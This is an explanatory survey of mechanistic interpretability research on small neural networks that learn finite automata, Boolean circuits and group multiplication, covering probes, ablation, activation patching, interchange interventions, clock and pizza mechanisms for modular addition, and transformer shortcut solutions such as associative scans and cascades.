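# Reverse-engineering small neural networks that run finite automata and Boolean circuits

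## Automata, Boolean circuits and the tools for looking inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation a trained neural network performs from its weights and its activations, the values it computes as it runs. For most tasks networks perform, such as continuing an English sentence, nobody can write down the correct procedure, so researchers have little to check a proposed explanation against. Some researchers therefore train small networks on problems that textbook algorithms already solve, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. They then examine each network to find out whether it runs the textbook algorithm, a different one, or a set of shortcuts that happen to give the right answers.

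Most of the tasks come from finite automata and Boolean circuits. The networks are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and range from single-layer models to pretrained language models with more than 100 million parameters. A few are plain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), stacks of fully connected layers.

### Finite automata

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads symbols one at a time and moves from state to state by a fixed rule. Without its output rule it is a semiautomaton, which consists of a finite set of states $Q$, a finite set of input symbols $\Sigma$, and a transition function $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$ that gives the next state from the current state and the symbol read. From a starting state $q_0$, the input $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_T$ produces the states

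$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) call producing this whole sequence of states "simulation". Adding an initial state and a function from states to outputs turns a semiautomaton back into an automaton (*The Transformation Logics*, 2023).

The parity counter is about the smallest nontrivial automaton. It has two states, 0 and 1, and reads two symbols, also 0 and 1. Reading a 1 flips the state and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged, so $\delta(q, \sigma) = q + \sigma \bmod 2$. If it starts in state 0 and reads 0110, its states after each symbol are 0, 1, 0, 0. The final 0 means the string has an even number of 1s.

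We can also treat each symbol as a function from states to states, which is important for understanding what transformers do. In the parity counter, 0 leaves the state unchanged and 1 swaps the two states. We can compose these functions before knowing the starting state (11 does the same as 0), and we can group the compositions in any way. For the parity counter, composition only ever produces these two functions. Liu and colleagues also list a Rubik's Cube as a semiautomaton, where the number of functions is enormous and the order of the moves matters.

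### Boolean circuits

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates (AND, OR, NOT) that computes a true-or-false output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) formally defines it as a directed acyclic graph whose gates can be listed so that each comes after the gates feeding it. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

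XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, takes four basic gates:

$$x \text{ XOR } y = (x \text{ OR } y) \text{ AND NOT } (x \text{ AND } y).$$

The OR rules out the case where both inputs are false, and the negated AND rules out the case where both are true. The longest path runs through the inner AND, the NOT and the outer AND, so the depth is three.

XOR is also the transition function of the parity counter, so the counter unrolls into a Boolean circuit that is a row of XOR blocks. The wire between neighbouring blocks carries the state. For 0110 the row computes ((0 XOR 1) XOR 1) XOR 0 and is three blocks deep. Because XOR is associative, a balanced tree that computes (0 XOR 1) XOR (1 XOR 0) gives the same answer, 0, and is two blocks deep. For 1,024 symbols, the row is 1,023 blocks deep and the tree is 10. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026)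 contains a computer-checked proof that the tree computes parity at every input length.

The tree computes only the final state, and the intermediate states need extra gates. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) also notes that one automaton handles strings of every length, while a Boolean circuit has a fixed number of inputs and so handles strings of only one length. A problem over all lengths therefore needs a family of circuits.

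### What a transformer layer does

A transformer keeps one vector at each position of its input. This vector is the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. A layer has two parts. In the attention part, position $i$ receives a weighted average $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is a vector computed from position $j$ and the weights $a_{ij}$, which sum to one, depend on how well a "query" vector at $i$ matches a "key" vector at $j$. Attention is the only place where information crosses from one position to another. The MLP part then applies the same function at each position separately. If $h$ stands for the residual stream at all positions, a layer does

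$$h \leftarrow h + \text{attention}(h), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{MLP}(h).$$

(Working transformers also rescale the vectors along the way, a step that Liu and colleagues leave out of their formal model.)

An automaton takes one step per symbol, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers however long the input is. Liu and colleagues mention inputs of thousands of tokens and depths as small as six. A recurrent network avoids this mismatch because it applies the same update at each symbol, as the automaton does. A transformer could imitate the automaton by computing one transition per layer, but then it would need as many layers as there are symbols. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *Ceiling of a Task* that information travels at most $L$ steps in one pass through $L$ layers, though a single step may cross any distance. When they trained small transformers to multiply out sequences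 of group elements without writing down intermediate results, accuracy stayed high only up to a certain input length, and that length grew with the number of layers.

A transformer can simulate some automata without computing each state from the previous one. Liu and colleagues prove that a single transformer layer can simulate the parity counter. Attention gathers the running count of 1s at every position in parallel, and the MLP reduces it modulo 2. On 0110, attention that weights all positions so far equally gives the averages 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. Multiplying by the position gives the counts 0, 1, 2, 2, and the remainders after division by 2 are the automaton's states, 0, 1, 0, 0. The MLP needs the position because an average of 1/2 means state 1 at the second symbol and state 0 at the fourth. Liu and colleagues call a simulation with far fewer layers than symbols a shortcut solution. This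 one, called the counting network below, is a good example for trying out the tools, although the proof doesn't show whether training finds it.

Complexity theory addresses how far such savings can go. TC0 is the class of problems that Boolean circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where each gate may take any number of inputs and a majority gate is true when most of its inputs are. Majority gates can count in one level, so parity belongs to TC0. *Topology inside NC¹* (2026) defines NC1 as allowing depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length but limiting each gate to a constant number of inputs. The XOR tree is an NC1 construction, and NC1 covers every finite automaton. TC0 lies inside NC1, but nobody has proved that the two differ, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November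 2026) still assumes that they do. He and colleagues start from a theorem that TC0 contains anything a fixed-depth transformer computes in one pass if the number of bits in its numbers grows only logarithmically with the input length. According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), the limit drops to AC0 if the number of bits is constant and the transformer rounds after every operation. AC0 is TC0 without the majority gates, and it does not contain parity. So if TC0 and NC1 do differ, there are automata that no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can simulate once the input is long enough, such as one that tracks arbitrary rearrangements of five objects. These results do not determine what a particular network does on strings of 100 symbols.

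### Probes and ablation

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations while the network stays frozen. For a parity network, a researcher would collect the residual stream at some layer over many strings, label each position with the true state, fit a linear classifier, and measure its accuracy on new strings. Chance accuracy is 50 percent if the strings are random.

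A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that any later part of the network uses it. In the counting network, for example, each part of a layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the current symbol normally remains readable after the attention step, and a probe for that symbol would score close to 100 percent. Yet the MLP doesn't need a separate copy, because the average already includes the symbol. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) treat this as the basic limit of probing, because there is no guarantee that what a probe finds plays any causal role in the network's behaviour.

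A linear probe can also fail when the information is present but in a form it cannot detect. Just before the MLP acts, the residual stream of the counting network holds an average and a position, which together determine the state. A linear probe for the state would still do badly on all but the shortest strings, because even and odd counts alternate along a line and no single threshold separates them.

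Finding out what a network uses requires intervening on it. The crudest intervention is zero ablation, which replaces some activations with zeros. If the attention output in the counting network is set to zero, the MLP receives a count of 0 at every position and outputs 0 everywhere, which is right about half the time on random strings. This shows that the attention head matters but not what it carries, because zeroing removes everything in the activation at once, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They consider mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a dataset, slightly more principled because zero is not a special value. Mean ablation can still produce activations that the network doesn't normally encounter. Over random strings, the counting network's mean attention output is 1/2. At the third symbol, this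 corresponds to a count of 1.5, which no real string produces.

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" attention heads in language models, which take over part of the work when a researcher disables the head that normally does it. In one measurement, the backup compensated for about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so the ablation showed only the remaining 0.3.

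### Activation patching

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, saves the activations from one run, and puts some of them into the other run. Take 0110 as the clean input, with final state 0, and 1110 as the corrupted one, with final state 1. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, build their pairs in this way, by changing the first item of a sequence, and measure the effect with the normalized logit difference. Let LD be the log-probability of the clean answer minus the log-probability of the corrupted answer. Then

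$$\text{NLD} = \frac{\text{LD}(\text{corrupted run with patch}) - \text{LD}(\text{corrupted run})}{\text{LD}(\text{clean run}) - \text{LD}(\text{corrupted run})}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Suppose the network assigns probability 0.9 to the right answer on both inputs. LD is then about 2.2 on the clean run and −2.2 on the corrupted run. A patch that brings the probability of each answer to 0.5 gives an LD of 0 and so scores 0.5.

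In the counting network, patching the first position before the attention step restores the answer (NLD near 1). Patching the same position after the layer has no effect, because the fourth position has already received the information it uses, and patching the fourth position after attention restores the answer again. In a network that used one layer for each transition, the effect of the first symbol would instead pass through the second position at the second layer and the third position at the third, and patching either position at the right layer would restore the clean answer. Patching can therefore distinguish between two networks that give the same output on every input.

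In activation patching, copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C computes A AND B, restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still wrong, but corrupting either one breaks the result. If C computes A OR B, restoring either is enough, and corrupting only one has no effect. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss parts of the subnetwork responsible for the behaviour.

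The choice of measure also affects the results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares two measures on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. With one way of corrupting the input, the relative weight of the subject's last word-piece was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues for logit-based measures over a simple count of flipped predictions, which misses any effect too small to change the answer.

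Every patching result also depends on the inputs used. Patching between 0110 and 1110 can reveal components that respond to the first symbol. Both strings have length four, so components that encode position take the same values in both runs and patching them has no effect, even though the counting network could not work without them.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention combines activation patching in a network with the same intervention in an explicit algorithm. In Geiger and colleagues' version, one picks a variable in the algorithm, the part of the network thought to correspond to it, and two inputs, a base and a source. The algorithm and the network both run on the base input, but with the chosen variable and the chosen part of the network set to the values they would have on the source input. If the two outputs agree for every pair of inputs, the algorithm and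 the network match causally under that correspondence. The share of pairs on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

For the parity counter, suppose the variable is $q_2$, the state after two symbols. The base is 0110, where $q_2 = 1$, and the source is 0011, where $q_2 = 0$. Both strings end in state 0. If the base computation uses the source's value of $q_2$, the remaining symbols, 1 and 0, lead to state 1. Neither string gives this answer by itself, so a network cannot get it right by carrying over the source's final answer.

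The counting network fails this test. After its single layer, the second position holds $q_2$ exactly, and a probe there would recover it perfectly. But the fourth position computes its own count and never reads the second position's result. Swapping the value at the second position therefore leaves the final output at 0, where the automaton's would be 1. Over all 256 ordered pairs of four-symbol strings, the algorithm and network agree on 128, which is chance level for two possible answers. These are the pairs in which base and source have the same $q_2$.

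Geiger and colleagues give an even smaller case, a network whose weights they set by hand. It has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two hidden units with values $0.45x + 0.05y$ and $0.05x + 0.5y$. It adds the two values, subtracts 1, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. It computes AND correctly on all four inputs. The natural interpretation is that the first unit stands for $x$ and the second for $y$. If the first unit's value is taken from the input (true, false) and the second's from (false, true), both variables are true under this interpretation and the output should be "true". But the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible interchanges fail in this way, so the network's accuracy under interchange is 81.25 percent. One training step on a failed interchange shifted the weights slightly and raised this accuracy to 100 percent, without changing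 the network's outputs on ordinary inputs. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) works through another network with perfect accuracy on its task but imperfect accuracy under interchange.

### Same outputs, same states, same causal steps

All these checks depend on knowing the algorithm. Researchers can use it to compute the correct state at every position in as many strings as they need (Li and colleagues used a million sequences of 100 permutations for each of two tasks), and to work out what would follow if, say, $q_2$ had been 0. They can also use it to make predictions in advance. Li and colleagues worked out what probing and patching should show under four different algorithms, then compared these predictions with results from language models such as Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters. For instance, if a model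 reading $T$ symbols performed one transition per layer, a probe at layer $l$ should read the correct state for a fraction $l/T$ of positions. They note that matching such a pattern is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the algorithm.

Saying that a network "implements" an automaton can mean three different things, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from confusing them. It may mean only that the network and the automaton give the same outputs. Accuracy on fresh strings tests this for the lengths included, and a network can pass using any mechanism. It may also mean that the automaton's states are present inside the network, which is what probes test. The counting network passes this test too, since each $q_t$ is present at its own position. Or it may mean that the network takes the same causal steps, so that changing a state inside it has the same effect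 as changing that state in the automaton. Only interventions can test this claim, and the counting network fails them.

The causal claim is the strongest. Perfect interchange accuracy over all pairs of inputs implies correct outputs, because the pairs include each input with itself, where the swap changes nothing. The converse is false, as the AND network shows. The causal claim is always relative to a proposed correspondence between variables and parts of the network, called a causal alignment.

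A failed test is evidence against the alignment, but the variable may still be elsewhere in the network, perhaps spread over many neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes an extended form of the interchange for variables that are spread out in this way. Passing the test does not rule out other explanations, and a small network that computes XOR admits thousands of them.

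## Learning a single transition: modular addition and group multiplication

The smallest thing a network can learn about an automaton is how to compute the next state from the current state and a symbol. Most research on this single step uses automata whose steps can all be undone, such as the parity counter, where a second 1 reverses the effect of the first. Each symbol of such an automaton acts as a function on the states. Composing these functions produces a group, and learning one step amounts to learning the group's multiplication table.

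Three objects in a row can be rearranged in six ways: leave them alone, swap two of them (three ways), or rotate all three (two ways). Doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the six. One of them changes nothing, each has an inverse that undoes it, and the way a chain of rearrangements is grouped doesn't affect the result. Any set with an operation that has these properties is a group. The order of the rearrangements can still matter. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BCA, while the opposite order gives CAB. If the state is the total rearrangement so far and the symbol is the next rearrangement, the transition function is a six-by-six table.

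Mathematicians call this group S3. The networks below mostly learn either S5 or a cyclic group. S5 consists of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, and composing a long sequence of them is a much harder problem than composing two. A cyclic group consists of the numbers 0 to p − 1 under addition modulo p, and the parity counter is the case p = 2. A network receives two elements a and b and gives every candidate answer c a score, called a logit. Its answer is the candidate with the highest logit. Each element enters as an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 lies between 3 and 5.

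### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The model quickly memorized these sums but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

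They found that the network places each number on a circle. For some whole number k, the frequency, number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle. The attention and MLP parts then form products of these values, which give the sine and cosine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

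The last step is linear. For each candidate c it combines these two values with the fixed numbers cos(wc) and sin(wc) to get

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

which equals 1 if c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise.

Take p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, so that the right answer is 2. At frequency 1 the numbers are 72 degrees apart, and 3 and 4 sit at 216 and 288 degrees. The product formulas give a cosine of (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81 and a sine of 0.59. These are the coordinates of 144 degrees, where the number 2 sits. The candidates then score as follows:

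| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The right answer scores highest at any single frequency, but its lead is tiny when p is large. For p = 113, the best wrong candidate scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. The wrong candidates that score well differ between frequencies, so summing over several frequencies leaves only the right answer with a high score. The network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

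A weighted sum of five such cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss (the error that training minimizes) much higher, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70 percent. The mechanism formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, well before accuracy improved. Accuracy then rose suddenly as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorized answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a network that instead generates an image of the answer.

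### Matrices or cosets

S5 has no circle to put its elements on, because the order of rearrangements matters and the order of rotations of a circle doesn't. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a rule that covers every finite group. It uses representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every element g so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

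$$\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1}) = \rho(abc^{-1}),$$

where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which is what remains when c = ab. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations by 2πka/p and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the trigonometric mechanism is a special case.

Every representation breaks down into irreducible ones, which cannot be split further. S5 has six nontrivial irreducible representations. The "sign" representation assigns +1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The "standard" representation uses four-by-four matrices whose trace is the number of objects left in place minus one, so the trace is 4 for the identity and at most 2 for any other rearrangement.

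Their main S5 network was an MLP with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Of these, 7 represented only the sign representation, 119 only the standard one, and 2 never fired. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. Removing the standard ρ(ab) from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Yet ρ(ab) explained only 11.3 percent of the variance of the standard neurons, and ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately explained most of the rest. The paper did not fully explain how the neurons could multiply two matrices using ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

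Chughtai and his co-authors tested universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same thing. They trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four random starts each, and found their algorithm in all of them. But the number and choice of representations varied with the random start. They concluded that networks learn mechanisms from one family (weak universality) but not the same mechanism every time (strong universality). They were puzzled that, over 50 S5 networks, the standard representation turned up much more often than standard-sign, which has matrices of the same size.

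Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, examined the same architecture on S5 and S6 but concluded that it does not multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign. With three objects, for example, a neuron could help determine whether two rearrangements in a row carry the object in place 1 to place 3. They do so exactly when the place where the first rearrangement puts that object is the place from which the second fills place 3. The neuron can compare these two places by giving the three places the values 2, 0 and −2, then subtracting the second value from the first. The result is zero exactly when the places match. The S5 neuron they work through does this with the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

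The rearrangements that send object 1 to the same place form a coset. A coset is built from a subgroup, which is a smaller group inside the group, such as the two rearrangements that keep the object in place 1 where it is. Following each rearrangement in the subgroup with the same fixed rearrangement gives a coset. The cosets divide the six rearrangements into three pairs. So the neuron's input depends only on which cosets a and b belong to.

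ReLU outputs zero for a negative difference as well as for no difference, so a second neuron with the signs reversed detects the negative differences. When either neuron fires, object 1 has certainly not gone to place 3, and the output layer favours the candidates that send it elsewhere. For five objects there are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, and together they identify every rearrangement.

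In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 on S6, more than 99 percent of the neurons showed some coset structure, and most took almost exactly one value per coset. The account also predicted that replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because each neuron would then do the work of a pair. With this change, accuracy stayed at 100 percent and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the sign of only one of the two inputs, which breaks the cancellation, reduced accuracy to zero.

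Most of the evidence from logits fits both accounts. The trace of the standard representation at abc⁻¹ is the number of places where ab and c agree, minus one, so a network that counts agreements through cosets produces the trace without computing ρ(ab) as a matrix product. Stander and colleagues made this argument in general form.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the matter in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They noticed that each neuron both belonged to one irreducible representation and was constant on cosets. Such a neuron must get its values from a finite set of vectors that the matrices ρ(g) permute. For S3 these can be the corners of an equilateral triangle, which the six rearrangements rotate and reflect. For the standard representation of S5 they are five evenly spaced vectors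 in four dimensions.

An ideal network has one neuron for every ordered pair (u, v) of these vectors, including pairs of a vector with itself. Up to scaling, that neuron adds

$$-\,\big(u^\top \rho(c)\, v\big)\;\text{ReLU}\big[u^\top \rho(a)\, r - r^\top \rho(b)\, v\big]$$

to the logit of c, where r is a fixed vector that all the neurons share. The elements a and b each turn one vector of the pair into another member of the set. If the two resulting vectors coincide, the ReLU gives zero. For the correct c, these are also the pairs that would have carried the largest penalty, so the right answer escapes it. A wrong c has its largest penalties on other pairs, where the ReLU can be positive.

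This structure also explains the puzzling order in which the S5 networks prefer representations, which follows the number of vectors each representation needs rather than the size of its matrices. The standard representation needs five vectors and therefore 25 neurons, while standard-sign needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons.

To test the explanation, Wu and his co-authors turned it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The program builds the ideal network that the explanation describes. In that network, the right answer wins by the same margin on every input, so a single run is enough to find it. The program then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. The real network must be right on every input where the margin is larger than this limit. A mistaken explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false.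 A good explanation should also save time, because the program can skip most of the work of running the network on all 14,400 pairs.

They trained 100 networks on S5. Running every input took 2.20 seconds on average and gave the exact accuracy, 100 percent. The program based on their explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. Inspection showed that 45 networks lacked the ideal structure, because some pairs of vectors were missing or r varied between neurons. Among the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent. A program based on cosets alone guaranteed 0 percent for every network.

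The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because somebody has to decide how to translate a verbal explanation into a program, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their choices for the coset version may have been too pessimistic. Their other objection to the coset account is more damaging. They repeated the earlier interventions on a network in which the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction, so sign reversals and the absolute-value trick are poor at telling the accounts apart. Both earlier papers seem to have described individual neurons correctly without fully explaining how they combine. Nobody in this exchange had a full explanation for roughly half of the S5 networks.

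### Clocks, pizzas and whether there is one algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that transformers can learn modular addition in more than one way. They compared two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one that gave both inputs the same fixed weight, so its attention could add the inputs but not multiply them. They called Nanda's mechanism the clock, because it adds angles as a clock adds hours, and found a different mechanism in the second network.

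The second network takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network works out which line it is. The lines cut the disc into slices, hence the name "pizza". The resulting logit is

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. ReLU neurons can approximate cos 2t without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to it and two ReLUs can compute each absolute value.

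The factor makes some sums harder than others. Modulo 5, both 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 give 2, and the clock gives that answer the same score for both sums. The pizza at frequency 1 gives it 0.81 for 3 + 4 but only 0.31 for 0 + 2, because the points for 0 and 2 lie almost opposite each other. At frequency 2 the two scores swap, so each frequency compensates for the other's low score.

When Zhong and his co-authors reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained over 99 percent of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75 percent. Gradually restoring ordinary attention produced a sharp switch from pizza to clock. Only 34 percent of their one-layer transformers passed the strict test for circular embeddings, and at most 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve.

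Two later papers argue that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained MLPs and transformers of one to four layers. In nearly every first-layer neuron, the input to the ReLU was a wave in a plus a wave in b of the same frequency. Nanda had described the neurons with products of waves, but had measured them after the ReLU, which can itself introduce such products.

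McCracken and his co-authors compare the overall method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder restricts the number to a coset. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a neuron can still restrict the answer to an "approximate coset", a run of neighbours on the circle for its frequency. Each frequency puts different numbers next to each other, so a few frequencies together leave only one candidate. According to a theorem in the paper, four random frequencies modulo 113 give at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. The number of frequencies their networks learned grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

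Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined two trained networks that Zhong's team had published, one labelled clock and one labelled pizza. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the neurons' inputs to the ReLU. In the groups they show for both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points filled a disc, which is what adding the two embeddings produces. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur in practice.

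The evidence supports a narrower claim than "the same algorithm", because the two teams measured different things. Zhong's team mainly measured outputs, and found that the score of the right answer depended strongly on a − b in the fixed-attention network and much less in the ordinary one. The later team measured the inputs to the MLP, which are nearly identical in the two networks. The approximate-coset method is a template with details deliberately left open, so networks can share it and still differ in later steps. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that it extends to all groups, but they tested only cyclic ones and relied on Stander's results for permutations.

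He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why training finds these solutions. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, they proved that for any finite group, an idealized form of training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation with probability one. This training also brings the neuron's weights to the form uᵀρ(g)r, as in Wu's networks. The proof assumes that neurons square their input and that training uses the complete multiplication table, so it does not cover ReLU networks that generalize from a fraction of the entries.

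For modular addition, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a lottery-like competition between frequencies within each neuron. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this sort of analysis starts by writing the weights as waves, and so assumes part of what it should explain. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained alone need not settle on one frequency, and that this remains true under several natural versions of the training process.

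## Counters, memory cells and gridworlds in a few layers

A multiplication table covers one step of an automaton. A transformer that reads 100 symbols must simulate 100 steps in perhaps ten layers, and Liu and colleagues worked out when that is possible. They first built shortcut solutions by hand, then trained transformers on 19 semiautomata to see whether they would learn any. A shortcut is a family of networks, one for each input length T, whose depth grows more slowly than T. This definition includes some useless cases, such as a network wide enough to memorize the answer to every possible input, so they looked for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially with T.

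### Storing maps instead of states

Each input symbol defines a map from states to states. A network can store these maps and compose them before it has computed any state, so it does not need a separate layer for each transition.

A walker stands in a corridor of three squares, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The symbol R moves the walker one square right and L moves it one square left, unless a wall blocks the move, in which case the walker stays put. Liu and colleagues call this automaton a gridworld. We can write a move or sequence of moves as a list of where it sends squares 0, 1 and 2, so R is 122 and L is 001. R followed by L is 011, because a walker on square 2 stays there on R and then moves to 1 on L.

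Suppose the input is RRRLLRLR. Each position starts with the map of its own symbol. In the first round, each position composes its map with the map one place back. In the second round it uses the map two places back, and in the third the map four places back. Positions with nothing that far back keep their current map.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
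| Symbol | R | R | R | L | L | R | L | R |
| Start | 122 | 122 | 122 | 001 | 001 | 122 | 001 | 122 |
| Round 1 | 122 | 222 | 222 | 011 | 000 | 112 | 011 | 112 |
| Round 2 | 122 | 222 | 222 | 111 | 000 | 111 | 000 | 112 |
| Round 3 | 122 | 222 | 222 | 111 | 000 | 111 | 000 | 111 |
| State, starting from 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After round 2, position 8 has combined symbols 5 to 8 into the map 112, under which the walker's final square still depends on where it stood after symbol 4. Position 4 has combined symbols 1 to 4 into 111, which puts the walker on square 1 wherever it started. Round 3 combines the two maps. Before then, a probe for the state at position 8 could not be fully reliable, even though two of the three rounds are done.

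Computer scientists call this procedure an associative scan because it requires only that the grouping of compositions not change the result. Each round doubles the number of symbols a map covers, so T symbols take ⌈log₂ T⌉ rounds: 3 for 8 symbols, 7 for 100 and 10 for 1,000.

Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run one round per layer for any finite automaton. They place the positions at equal angles around a circle. One attention head attends to the current position, and a second, whose matching is rotated by a fixed angle, attends to the position 1, 2 or 4 places back. The MLP then composes the two maps. It can do this without memorizing every pair of maps, using a number of hidden units proportional to |Q|², the square of the number of states.

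### Counters, memory cells and cascades

In the scan, each head copies from a single position. A head can also average over all positions, which lets some automata run in a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Liu and colleagues build these solutions from two parts that take one layer each.

The first part is a counter modulo n. It works like the parity-counting network, except that an extra token at the start absorbs some of the attention. Every position therefore receives the running total divided by the same number, 2T, and the MLP no longer needs the position as an input. The MLP stores the remainder for each possible total separately, using four ReLU units per total, so its width, 4nT, grows with the length of the input.

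The second part is a memory cell. Some symbols write a value into it and a blank symbol leaves it unchanged, so its state is the last value written. An attention head can find that value by giving position j a score proportional to j/T, minus 1 if the symbol there is blank. The most recent write gets the highest score, and scaling up all the scores concentrates the attention on it. The MLP here needs only 4|Q| units.

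A cascade connects such parts in sequence. The first machine reads the input, and each later machine reads both the input and the states of the machines before it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car on a circular track with two commands, "advance" and "reverse". If the track has four squares and the commands are advance, advance, reverse, advance, reverse, advance, a parity counter applied to the reversals gives the direction after each command as +, +, −, −, +, +. Combining the directions with the advances gives the signed moves +1, +1, 0, −1, 0, +1, and a counter modulo 4 adds these up to give the squares 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2. Neither count requires simulating the car step by step. On a track of three squares, the car is the same automaton as the six rearrangements of three objects.

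Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that a cascade of simpler machines can simulate any finite semiautomaton. In each of these machines, each input symbol either permutes the states or resets the machine to one particular state. To simulate such a machine, the network needs the product of all permutations since the last reset. It computes the product from the start of the input, uses a memory cell to fetch its value at the reset, and cancels that part.

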